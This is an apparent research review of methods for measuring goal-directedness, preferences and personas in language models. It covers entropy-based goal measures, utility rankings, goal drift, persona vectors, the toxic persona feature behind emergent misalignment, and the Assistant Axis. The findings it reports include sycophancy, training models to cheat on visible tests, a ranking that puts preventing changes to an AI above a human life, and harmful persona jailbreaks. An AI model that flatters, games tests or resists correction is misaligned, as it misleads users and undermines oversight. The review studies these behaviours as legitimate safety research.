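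An agent can pursue a goal and still be bad at it, so the prediction has to allow for any level of success. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They then pick whichever of these maximum entropy policies best predicts the agent's real choices, and compare its predictions with uniform guessing:

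MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_me(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the agent has when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The maximum is over all maximum entropy policies π_me for the utility function U. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a mouse can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The maximum entropy policies all move towards the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)), where β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the predicted mouse moves at random, and as β grows it almost always gets the cheese. The best prediction is the policy that also succeeds 80% of the time, which has β = log 2. Its average log probability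 is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable, with a log probability of 0, so its MEG would be 0.69.

With many decisions in a row, an algorithm has to search for β:

1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Work backwards from the last decision to find the maximum entropy policy for that β.
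3. Subtract that policy's average utility from the agent's.
4. Raise β if the result is positive and lower it if the result is negative, then repeat until the two averages match.

The 80% mouse has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At β = 0 the predicted mouse averages 0, so the algorithm raises β until the predicted mouse also averages 0.6. If nobody knows what the agent might be optimising, the algorithm can represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it along with β. This search can miss the best-fitting utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.

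MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG. MEG is zero for an agent that acts at random, and for any goal that the agent's decisions can't affect. It reaches its maximum, the sum of log |dom(D)| over all decisions, only if the agent follows the uniquely best policy or the uniquely worst one. A mouse that always runs away from cheese therefore scores 0.69 as well. This is deliberate, because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to relate to the cheese by accident. More decisions also provide more evidence, so a mouse that faced ten separate choices like this one and succeeded in 80% of them would score 1.9. Comparing scores therefore makes sense only within one task.

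Another of their theorems shows that if an agent's decisions can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. An assistant that sought approval only because approval leads to high ratings would score at least as high for approval as for ratings. A high score therefore doesn't identify an agent's ultimate goal.

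MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG only on simple policies in a small grid world. To apply it to a language model, researchers have to name an outcome outside the model's text, such as whether a user signs up for a newsletter. Computing MEG with respect to the text itself would be pointless because, as with the bottle cap's objective, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. Researchers also need to be able to run other policies in the same environment, so logs of past conversations aren't enough.

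MEG also doesn't distinguish a goal in the prompt from a goal in the weights. To measure the second kind, researchers would have to keep the goal out of every prompt and run the same test on the base model, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference fine-tuning. A score that rose only at the last stage would be evidence that preference fine-tuning had instilled the goal.

### Separating effort from ability

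A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor sense of smell, or it may not be very hungry. Its MEG is 0.19 in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by measuring ability first. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

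GD = ( E[R_π] − E[R_π₀] ) / ( max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀] )

R is the return, which measures how well the task went. π is the model's policy, and π₀ is a policy that picks actions at random. The maximum is over all policies π* with the model's level of ability, c. A GD of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly in absolute terms, and a GD of 0 means it did no better than chance.

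The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers give it a separate task where it only has to estimate one block's height. They then simulate a builder that makes errors as large as the model's in that separate task and picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

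With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average. Suppose the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model's real towers average 16.35 cm. Then GD = (16.35 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.75. The model achieved three-quarters of the gain over random choice that its measuring ability made possible.

In another task, the model divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and the researchers separately test how many arrangements it can generate, how accurately it evaluates them and whether it picks the best. In a third, the model builds the towers while 20% of its actions go wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The fourth task combines all of these.

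Everitt and colleagues tested eight fully trained assistants from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results can't show what any one stage of training contributed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Most of the others fell clearly short on at least some tasks, often because they didn't measure enough. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about a model. A system prompt with the words "really go for it" raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

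A short online review, *GDM paper*, objects that the method works only for tasks that split cleanly into subtasks, because the researchers must calculate the best possible result from the subtask scores. Few conversations split like this. Everitt and colleagues accept the restriction and reply that goal-directedness seems consistent enough across tasks that testing a few suitable ones is informative. The reviewer also considers the test nearly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, so researchers would learn little from it about stronger models.

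More importantly for the goal account, Everitt and colleagues measure only the goal given in the prompt. They acknowledge this and add that fine-tuning may have given models other aims, such as keeping answers short. A low score could therefore mean that a model has weak goals or a strong goal that conflicts with careful measuring.

But the same ratio could be used on a goal from training, such as approval. Researchers would first tell an assistant to pick whichever of two replies a particular user would like better. This would give the independent measurement of ability that a claim about approval-seeking needs. Then they would remove the instruction and see how often the assistant gives the reply that user likes. They would need cases in which the better-liked reply is the worse one, since a merely helpful assistant also pleases people. If the assistant picks correctly 90% of the time when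 told to please and gives the pleasing reply 60% of the time when not, and chance is 50%, the ratio is (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.25. An assistant that chose only on quality would score below zero.

### Choices that fit a single ranking

Another approach is to ask a model what it prefers and check whether the answers hang together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose. The prompt gives the model no goal, so whatever preferences appear come from training. The researchers repeated each question with the options swapped and fitted the choices with

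P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a share. If two outcomes' utilities differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks the better one 84% of the time.

If a model chose between options at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. More capable models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Among the disturbing rankings, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for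 one Japanese life.

Consistency alone is weak evidence of a goal. A model that always picks the larger of two cities makes consistent choices, but it isn't trying to make cities grow. It is also unclear which stage of training produces the consistency. Mazeika and colleagues mainly compare models of different capability rather than stages of training, and they suspect that shared pretraining data makes large models' utilities similar. If a base model already had the same ranking, preference fine-tuning didn't create it.

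Critics have questioned even the consistency of models' preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested the strict condition that if a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Nearly every model violated this condition by more than sampling noise could explain. The researchers conclude that no single ranking with random noise fits the choices, and that a mixture of several consistent rankings often fits better.

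This is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues than it seems, because the condition follows only if the noise is the same for every outcome, and their model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. Then A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time. That breaks the condition even though one ranking generated all the choices. A real cycle is stronger evidence, since their formula never produces one. Chawla and colleagues found some cycles, including one in a dilemma about a runaway car, where OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

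If a model's answers came from a mixture of speakers, we would expect them to reflect a mixture of rankings. But describing Qwen 2.5 14B's answers took the equivalent of about 4.5 rankings for isotope half-lives, compared with 2.8 for the moral dilemmas. Half-lives aren't a matter of values, so some of these mixtures may reflect patchy knowledge rather than several sets of preferences.

Other critics changed the circumstances. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same choices inside a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the typical pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked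 preventing changes to an AI above preventing a human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script and in none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that the model's preferences may have changed, or that the model may have been guessing what the user wanted in the essay. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) likewise reports that models' cultural preferences are erratic and depend heavily on context.

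*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a check that depends less on comparing unlike things. The check uses seven versions of one outcome, ordered from least to most desirable. A model with a stable utility for that outcome should prefer each version to the one before it.

### Whether preferences act as incentives

If an outcome is one of a model's goals, the model should work harder when the outcome depends on its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven assistants. They first reproduced the consistent rankings, which predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked each assistant to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the assistant had ranked either high or low. The other models that judged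 the work were shown the task but not what the sponsor would fund.

Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The assistants had room to improve, because work done after an appeal to try hard won 77% of comparisons, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also responded to some consequences. When success would fund something plainly harmful, their work got worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated consequence.

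This is good evidence that a consistent ranking is not, by itself, a goal in the sense the goal account requires. A supporter of that account could reply that the assistants didn't believe the sponsor was real, but would then have to explain why disbelief didn't also stop them from responding to harmful causes that were just as fictional.

Two papers report contrary evidence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks that the models then had to carry out, and found stable preferences, including one for leisure. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, and training objectives didn't explain them. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive it. Persistence may respond to a model's preferences even when the quality of its prose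 doesn't. Measuring both persistence and prose quality for the same models and outcomes would show whether the results conflict because of the measure used.

### Persistence under competing aims

A goal should also survive distraction. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four assistants manage a simulated fund with one of two goals, to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Emails and news articles then pushed for the opposite goal, without ever ordering the assistant to switch. The main score is

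drift = φ_baseline − φ_test

where φ is the share of the available money that the assistant invests in line with its goal, with and without the pressure. If φ falls from 80% to 60%, drift is 0.2. The researchers count any change in the other direction as zero.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift nearly vanished when the prompt called the goal the assistant's "one and only" and told it to ignore the other. In a harder version, the prompt told the assistant to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then to cut emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch. But after 64 simulated quarters of seeking profit, and while still receiving emails that encouraged it, the model failed to sell many of its old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after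 only 16 quarters.

The most likely explanation is that these assistants kept copying the pattern of their own earlier messages after their aim had changed, not that they had adopted profit as their own goal. When Arike and colleagues deleted the record of the profit phase but left the stocks in place, drift no longer rose with the length of that phase. They also replaced the assistant's earlier messages with nonsense. The more nonsense there was, the more the assistants failed to act on their goal, although most of the correlations between this failure and the original drift weren't statistically significant.

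All of this concerns goals in the prompt, as Arike and colleagues point out. While designing the experiment, they noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. This hints at goals from training, since developers train assistants for those qualities. A test of the goal account could reverse the design by having the prompt push against an aim that training is supposed to have instilled, and measuring how long the aim lasts.

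### Changing which action serves the aim

Psychologists have long used a similar idea to tell goals from habits in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it stops, but if it was pressing out of habit, it continues.

In the best-known case in machine learning, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They used reinforcement learning on the game's own reward, with no human preferences. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities and lacked only the intended aim.

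Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't seeking coins, but it didn't show what the agent was doing instead. The agent may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it may just have had a habit of going right. Both explanations predict that it will pass the coin. Testing the agent on a level that ends on the left would distinguish between them.

Researchers can apply the same method to language models. With the assistant that praises essays, they could vary both the quality of the essay and what the user hopes to hear.

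| Essay | User hopes for | Habit of praising | Seeks approval | Judges honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Praise | Praise | Praise | Praise |
| Good | Criticism | Praise | Criticism | Praise |
| Poor | Praise | Praise | Praise | Criticism |
| Poor | Criticism | Praise | Criticism | Criticism |

A habit of flattery and a desire for approval lead to the same behavior when users hope for praise, and almost all flattery in ordinary conversations occurs in such cases. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing cases in which users hope for criticism. The user has to convey this hope indirectly, for instance by complaining about a friend who is too kind, because an explicit request for criticism would put the goal in the prompt. Researchers would also have to check that the assistant picks up the hint.

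*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more generally for tests based on intervention. It aims to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise goals.

### Mice, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse.

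If there is no cheese, nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets any, so wandering at random looks the same as searching as well as possible, and MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. They are right that such a score can't show that the mouse doesn't want cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence, and when there is no cheese, the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence about whether it wants any.

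A stone can't move, so its best possible behaviour is also its only behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle this case. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, the stone's best result equals the random baseline, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. This is sensible, because the researcher can infer from it that the test doesn't apply.

Their next example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that whether the mouse counts as a collector of black holes then depends on how we set up the model. But once we specify a utility function, the answer is definite. If every move leads to the same utility, all the maximum entropy policies are uniform and MEG is zero. If falling in sooner is worth more, the moves differ in utility and MEG can be positive. The researcher chooses the function and therefore has to report it.

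The objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later. Each added condition gives a slightly different goal that fits the same behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues met this problem in their experiments. When they widened the rewarded area, an agent with the best possible policy still headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so it looked more strongly directed at those squares than at the whole area.

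Researchers can separate any two versions of a goal by finding a case where they call for different actions. In the grid world, for example, they could block the nearest squares. There will always be a finer version that they haven't tested, but the goal account only requires a description precise enough to predict new behaviour. A supporter who says the goal is "approval" therefore has to say whose approval, and whether it must come during the conversation.

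Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse walks away from it, she may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Her rival has to reason about her reasoning, and the calculations quickly become impossible. Assistants present a similar problem because users react to them. Researchers can avoid it by scripting the users' responses, but their results will then apply only to users who behave like the script.

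Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems correct, but it limits the score's usefulness less than they suggest, because a measure that depends on the method used can still support predictions. Hardness values, for example, depend on the test, and engineers still use them to predict which surface will scratch.

### What past behaviour can't settle

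*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent's choices are guided by a world model, an internal picture of how its actions affect things. It then derives bounds on what the agent will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what anyone can predict from behaviour alone, even with a perfect record of it.

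The CoinRun agent shows how wide such a gap can be. Before anyone moved the coin, the agent's play was equally consistent with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, so the chance that it would stop for a coin halfway along could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Watching it play a single level with the coin moved would have narrowed that range, which another million ordinary levels could not have done.

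It is also hard to tell from records of an assistant's ordinary conversations whether it aims to be helpful or to win a rater's approval, because both goals usually call for the same answer. The most informative tests may be ones that researchers can't safely run, such as giving an assistant real control over its own training.

### When the goal account would fail

A supporter of the goal account has to name the goal before the test, because a failed test rules out just one goal. If the named goal is the approval of the current user, several readings would count against the claim:

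- The assistant can tell which reply a user would prefer, but its ordinary replies don't lean that way.
- When users hope for criticism, the assistant goes on praising them.
- The assistant works no harder when better work would bring more approval, though it does work harder when told to.
- The model from before preference fine-tuning seeks approval just as much. The goal may then be real, but preference fine-tuning didn't instil it.

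Zhou and Ackerman's result is a reading of the third kind for the outcomes they tested. It counts against the claim that models pursue whatever they rank highly in forced choices. They didn't test approval, so the result doesn't count against approval as a goal.

A reading near zero is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. In the example with a ratio of 0.25, the assistant gave the pleasing reply 60% of the time instead of 50%. Researchers need about 200 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 20 cases they would usually miss it, so a supporter of the goal account could fairly ignore a reading near zero.

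## Looking for personas and goals inside the network

Behavioural tests can separate an assistant's habits from its goals if researchers can create a situation where the two lead to different replies, but that is sometimes impossible. Researchers with access to the network can also examine what happens inside it while it generates a reply.

### Reading, steering and patching

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance, so researchers have to find out what they do. There are three main ways to do this, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

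A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations. Researchers could collect activations from conversations where the user hopes for praise and from others where the user hopes for criticism, then train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new conversations, the activations contain the information, but the assistant may not use it.

Steering adds a direction v to the activations h as the model runs:

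h′ = h + α · v

where α sets the strength. If adding a "hopes for praise" direction makes the assistant praise a poor essay, the direction is sufficient to produce praise. That doesn't show that the assistant's ordinary praise comes about in this way.

Activation patching copies activations from one run, or one model, into another. Suppose two users submit the same poor essay, and the assistant praises it only for the user who hopes for praise. Researchers could repeat the run that produced the praise, replacing some of its activations with those from the other user's conversation. If the praise disappears, it depended on the activations that were replaced. If the praise remains, researchers can conclude less, because the network may hold the same information in several places.

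### Persona vectors

Steering requires a direction, and in *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues find one for a trait such as evil or sycophancy. A model answers the same questions under system prompts that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite. The researchers average the activations over each set of answers and subtract the second average from the first. In a toy model with only two activations per token, averages of (5, 2) with the trait and (1, 2) without it would give the vector (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

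According to the summary in *The persona selection model*, adding a persona vector to a language model's activations brings out the corresponding trait, and the activations also shift along that vector when a system prompt, examples in the prompt or training data encourage the trait. Marks and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that fine-tuning works like conditioning on evidence about a character.

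The overlap supports their view less than it seems. Hunter and colleagues found that, in a finished assistant, training on examples had quite different side effects from reading them in a prompt. Both findings can be true if prompting and training move the model along the same "evil" direction but change its other traits differently. A vector for one trait can't show whether the model also took on the rest of a character's traits.

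### The toxic persona feature

Contrasting prompts can only find directions that somebody has thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can find others. It is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is called a "feature", and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. It then compared GPT-4o with copies given supervised fine-tuning on bad advice. It took 1,000 of the features whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts and steered the original model with each one. It kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

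The researchers named the most effective feature the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became more active at 5% bad examples, but misaligned answers did not appear until 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

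The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers. The model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. This is close to what a supporter of the persona account would hope to find, and it came from reinforcement learning, although the reward was for being wrong, not for pleasing people.

The evidence fits the idea of a single character less well. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models. A supporter of the single-character account can reply that the new character combines several features, but should then predict which ones.

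The researchers kept only features that steered well, but some features might do so by chance. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using open models that also had supervised fine-tuning on bad advice. In three models, they steered with 50 random features from the same pool of features that fine-tuning had shifted most. The highest coherent misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less, compared with averages between 2.2% and 4.6% for features they had selected for their apparent meaning.

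Only 25 of the 126 selected features, across four models, produced misalignment. The most effective, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, raised the aligned model's misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. How much a feature's activity had risen during fine-tuning didn't predict how well it steered the model.

The study also shows why a feature's sufficiency and necessity for misalignment need separate tests. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the feature that had produced the most misalignment did not restore good behaviour across the fine-tuned copies. A feature can cause misalignment without being the one that fine-tuning relied on. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, strengthening a feature for claiming to be an assistant reduced the misalignment that followed bad medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

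Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents, tidied up and presented as the assistant's answers, mostly made the models incoherent, and misalignment never exceeded 4.6%. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% in the same model for answers based on random documents.

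This is some evidence against a simple version of the persona account, which predicts that an assistant that talks like a villain will become more villainous no matter who wrote the words. But the incoherence makes the failure hard to interpret, and the experiment doesn't show whether the format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference.

### The Assistant Axis

These features concern characters that developers want to avoid. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default persona instead. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including consultant, bard, ghost and hive. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They discarded answers where the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations for each role, much as Chen, Arditi and colleagues had done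 for traits.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of this direction. On each of the next nine directions, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

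Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles. The axis closely matches the leading direction. When they steered Qwen away from the Assistant and told it that it was an economist, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Without steering, it identified itself as a language model from Alibaba.

They also tested a milder intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant:

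h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Without capping, prompts that gave the models a harmful persona succeeded in 65% to 89% of attempts. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall scores on tests of ability. It worked only when applied to several layers at once, eight of 64 in Qwen and sixteen of 80 in Llama.

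A position on the axis shows how far the model is from its default Assistant persona, but not which persona has replaced it. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across many roles, the correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers in the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52.

The axis may also partly measure style, since assistants usually write plain explanations, unlike bards and ghosts. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical prose when pushed to extremes along it. The invented birthplace suggests that the axis affects identity too. Researchers could separate style from identity by recomputing the axis from human roles that write as plainly as the Assistant does.

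Lu and colleagues also asked whether the axis existed before the later training. They extracted it from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about therapists and consultants, and fewer about people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The direction therefore already distinguished helpful, professional people from others in the base models, but its association with being an AI seems to have come later.

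Repeating the role analysis on Gemma's base model gave nearly identical main directions. This comparison is weaker because the base model was processing answers that the assistant version had written. It shows that the base model can distinguish these characters in text it is given.

### OpenAI's goblins

If later training adjusts a default persona, a habit that belongs to that persona should appear in every context. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of this kind, which the company discovered by accident. Its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

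OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described a nerdy and playful AI mentor. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which works out to nearly 80 times as many per answer as in its other responses.

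The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Model-written answers containing goblins then ended up in the supervised fine-tuning data, which increased the mentions further. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

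Since OpenAI was rewarding a style, this case is closer to ordinary preference fine-tuning than the experiments with bad advice are. It also raises the question of why a habit learned under one prompt sometimes spreads to other prompts and sometimes doesn't. The three accounts, as people usually state them, don't explain this.

### Predicting how far a habit will spread

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. On this account, if the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, training changes the part shared across contexts and the new habit spreads, whereas a habit trained under a distant persona stays with that persona.

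They measure how narrowly a habit has been learned with

Δ(s_tr) = B(s_tr; s_tr) − average of B(s; s_tr) over other prompts s

B(s; s_tr) is how often the behaviour appears under prompt s after training under prompt s_tr. Δ is the rate under the training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts, excluding prompts that ask for the behaviour. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so Δ = 56.0 − 39.4 = 16.6 percentage points. If a behaviour appeared only under the training prompt, Δ would equal its rate under that prompt.

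The prediction uses a measurement made before any of this training. For each prompt, the researchers ran the model on 10,000 web texts and averaged its activations at the last input token. They then measured the cosine distance between this average and the average for the default, which has no added system prompt. Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens. They averaged the distance over a band of middle layers.

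The experiment used 15 training prompts, most of them characters such as an amnesiac or a merchant, and four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, sycophancy, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. Training two models on each combination of prompt and behaviour took 120 supervised fine-tuning runs. Prompts further from the default tended to produce narrower habits. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Distance therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama.

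A result like this is unusual in the debate about personas, because the measurement comes first and could have failed to predict anything. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the distance indicates only which of two prompts is likely to give the narrower habit, not how far a particular habit will spread.

The goblin case, which they cite as motivation, is hard for their model to explain. One of their 15 prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When they trained on goblins under this line, Δ was 61.9 points, so the habit hardly spread, whereas at OpenAI it spread everywhere. Reinforcement learning may spread habits further than supervised training does, or OpenAI's earlier training may have brought the Nerdy persona close to the default. Each explanation is a rescuing assumption until someone tests it. OpenAI could test the second by measuring the distance between the Nerdy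 persona and the default in its own models.

### Moving a prompt closer to the default

A correlation between distance and narrowness could have some other cause, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance and measured the effect. In one set of experiments, they trained a model on one behaviour under the default prompt, then on a second behaviour under a character prompt. When both stages taught goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, unsurprisingly, since the model had already learned to mention goblins everywhere. A more informative result is that teaching goblins first also reduced the narrowness of sycophancy, from 20.7 points to 7.4.

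In another set, the first stage taught no new behaviour. The researchers trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a character prompt exactly as it would have responded under the default. This reduced narrowness in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour that they tried. Under the playful mentor prompt, the results were:

| First stage | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Cheating on tests |
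|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor trained to respond like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor trained to respond like an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Unrelated pair of characters | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

In the second row, the distance fell by 94% and cheating spread completely, but goblins remained almost as narrow as before. In the last row, the distance barely changed, yet the narrowness of sycophancy still fell by 9 points, so some of the effect on sycophancy comes from extra training of any kind.

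The distance might also measure only how unusual a prompt is, not a persona, but a separate experiment provides evidence against this. The researchers trained Llama on risky financial advice under various triggers and counted misaligned answers to general questions. Under "The session number is 849172", the misalignment spread widely, with a narrowness of 8.2 points. It spread much less under a prompt that made the model a homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy, with a narrowness of 39.3. Both prompts are unusual, but only the homunculus is a character. Reporting the distances for these triggers as well would make the comparison much stronger.

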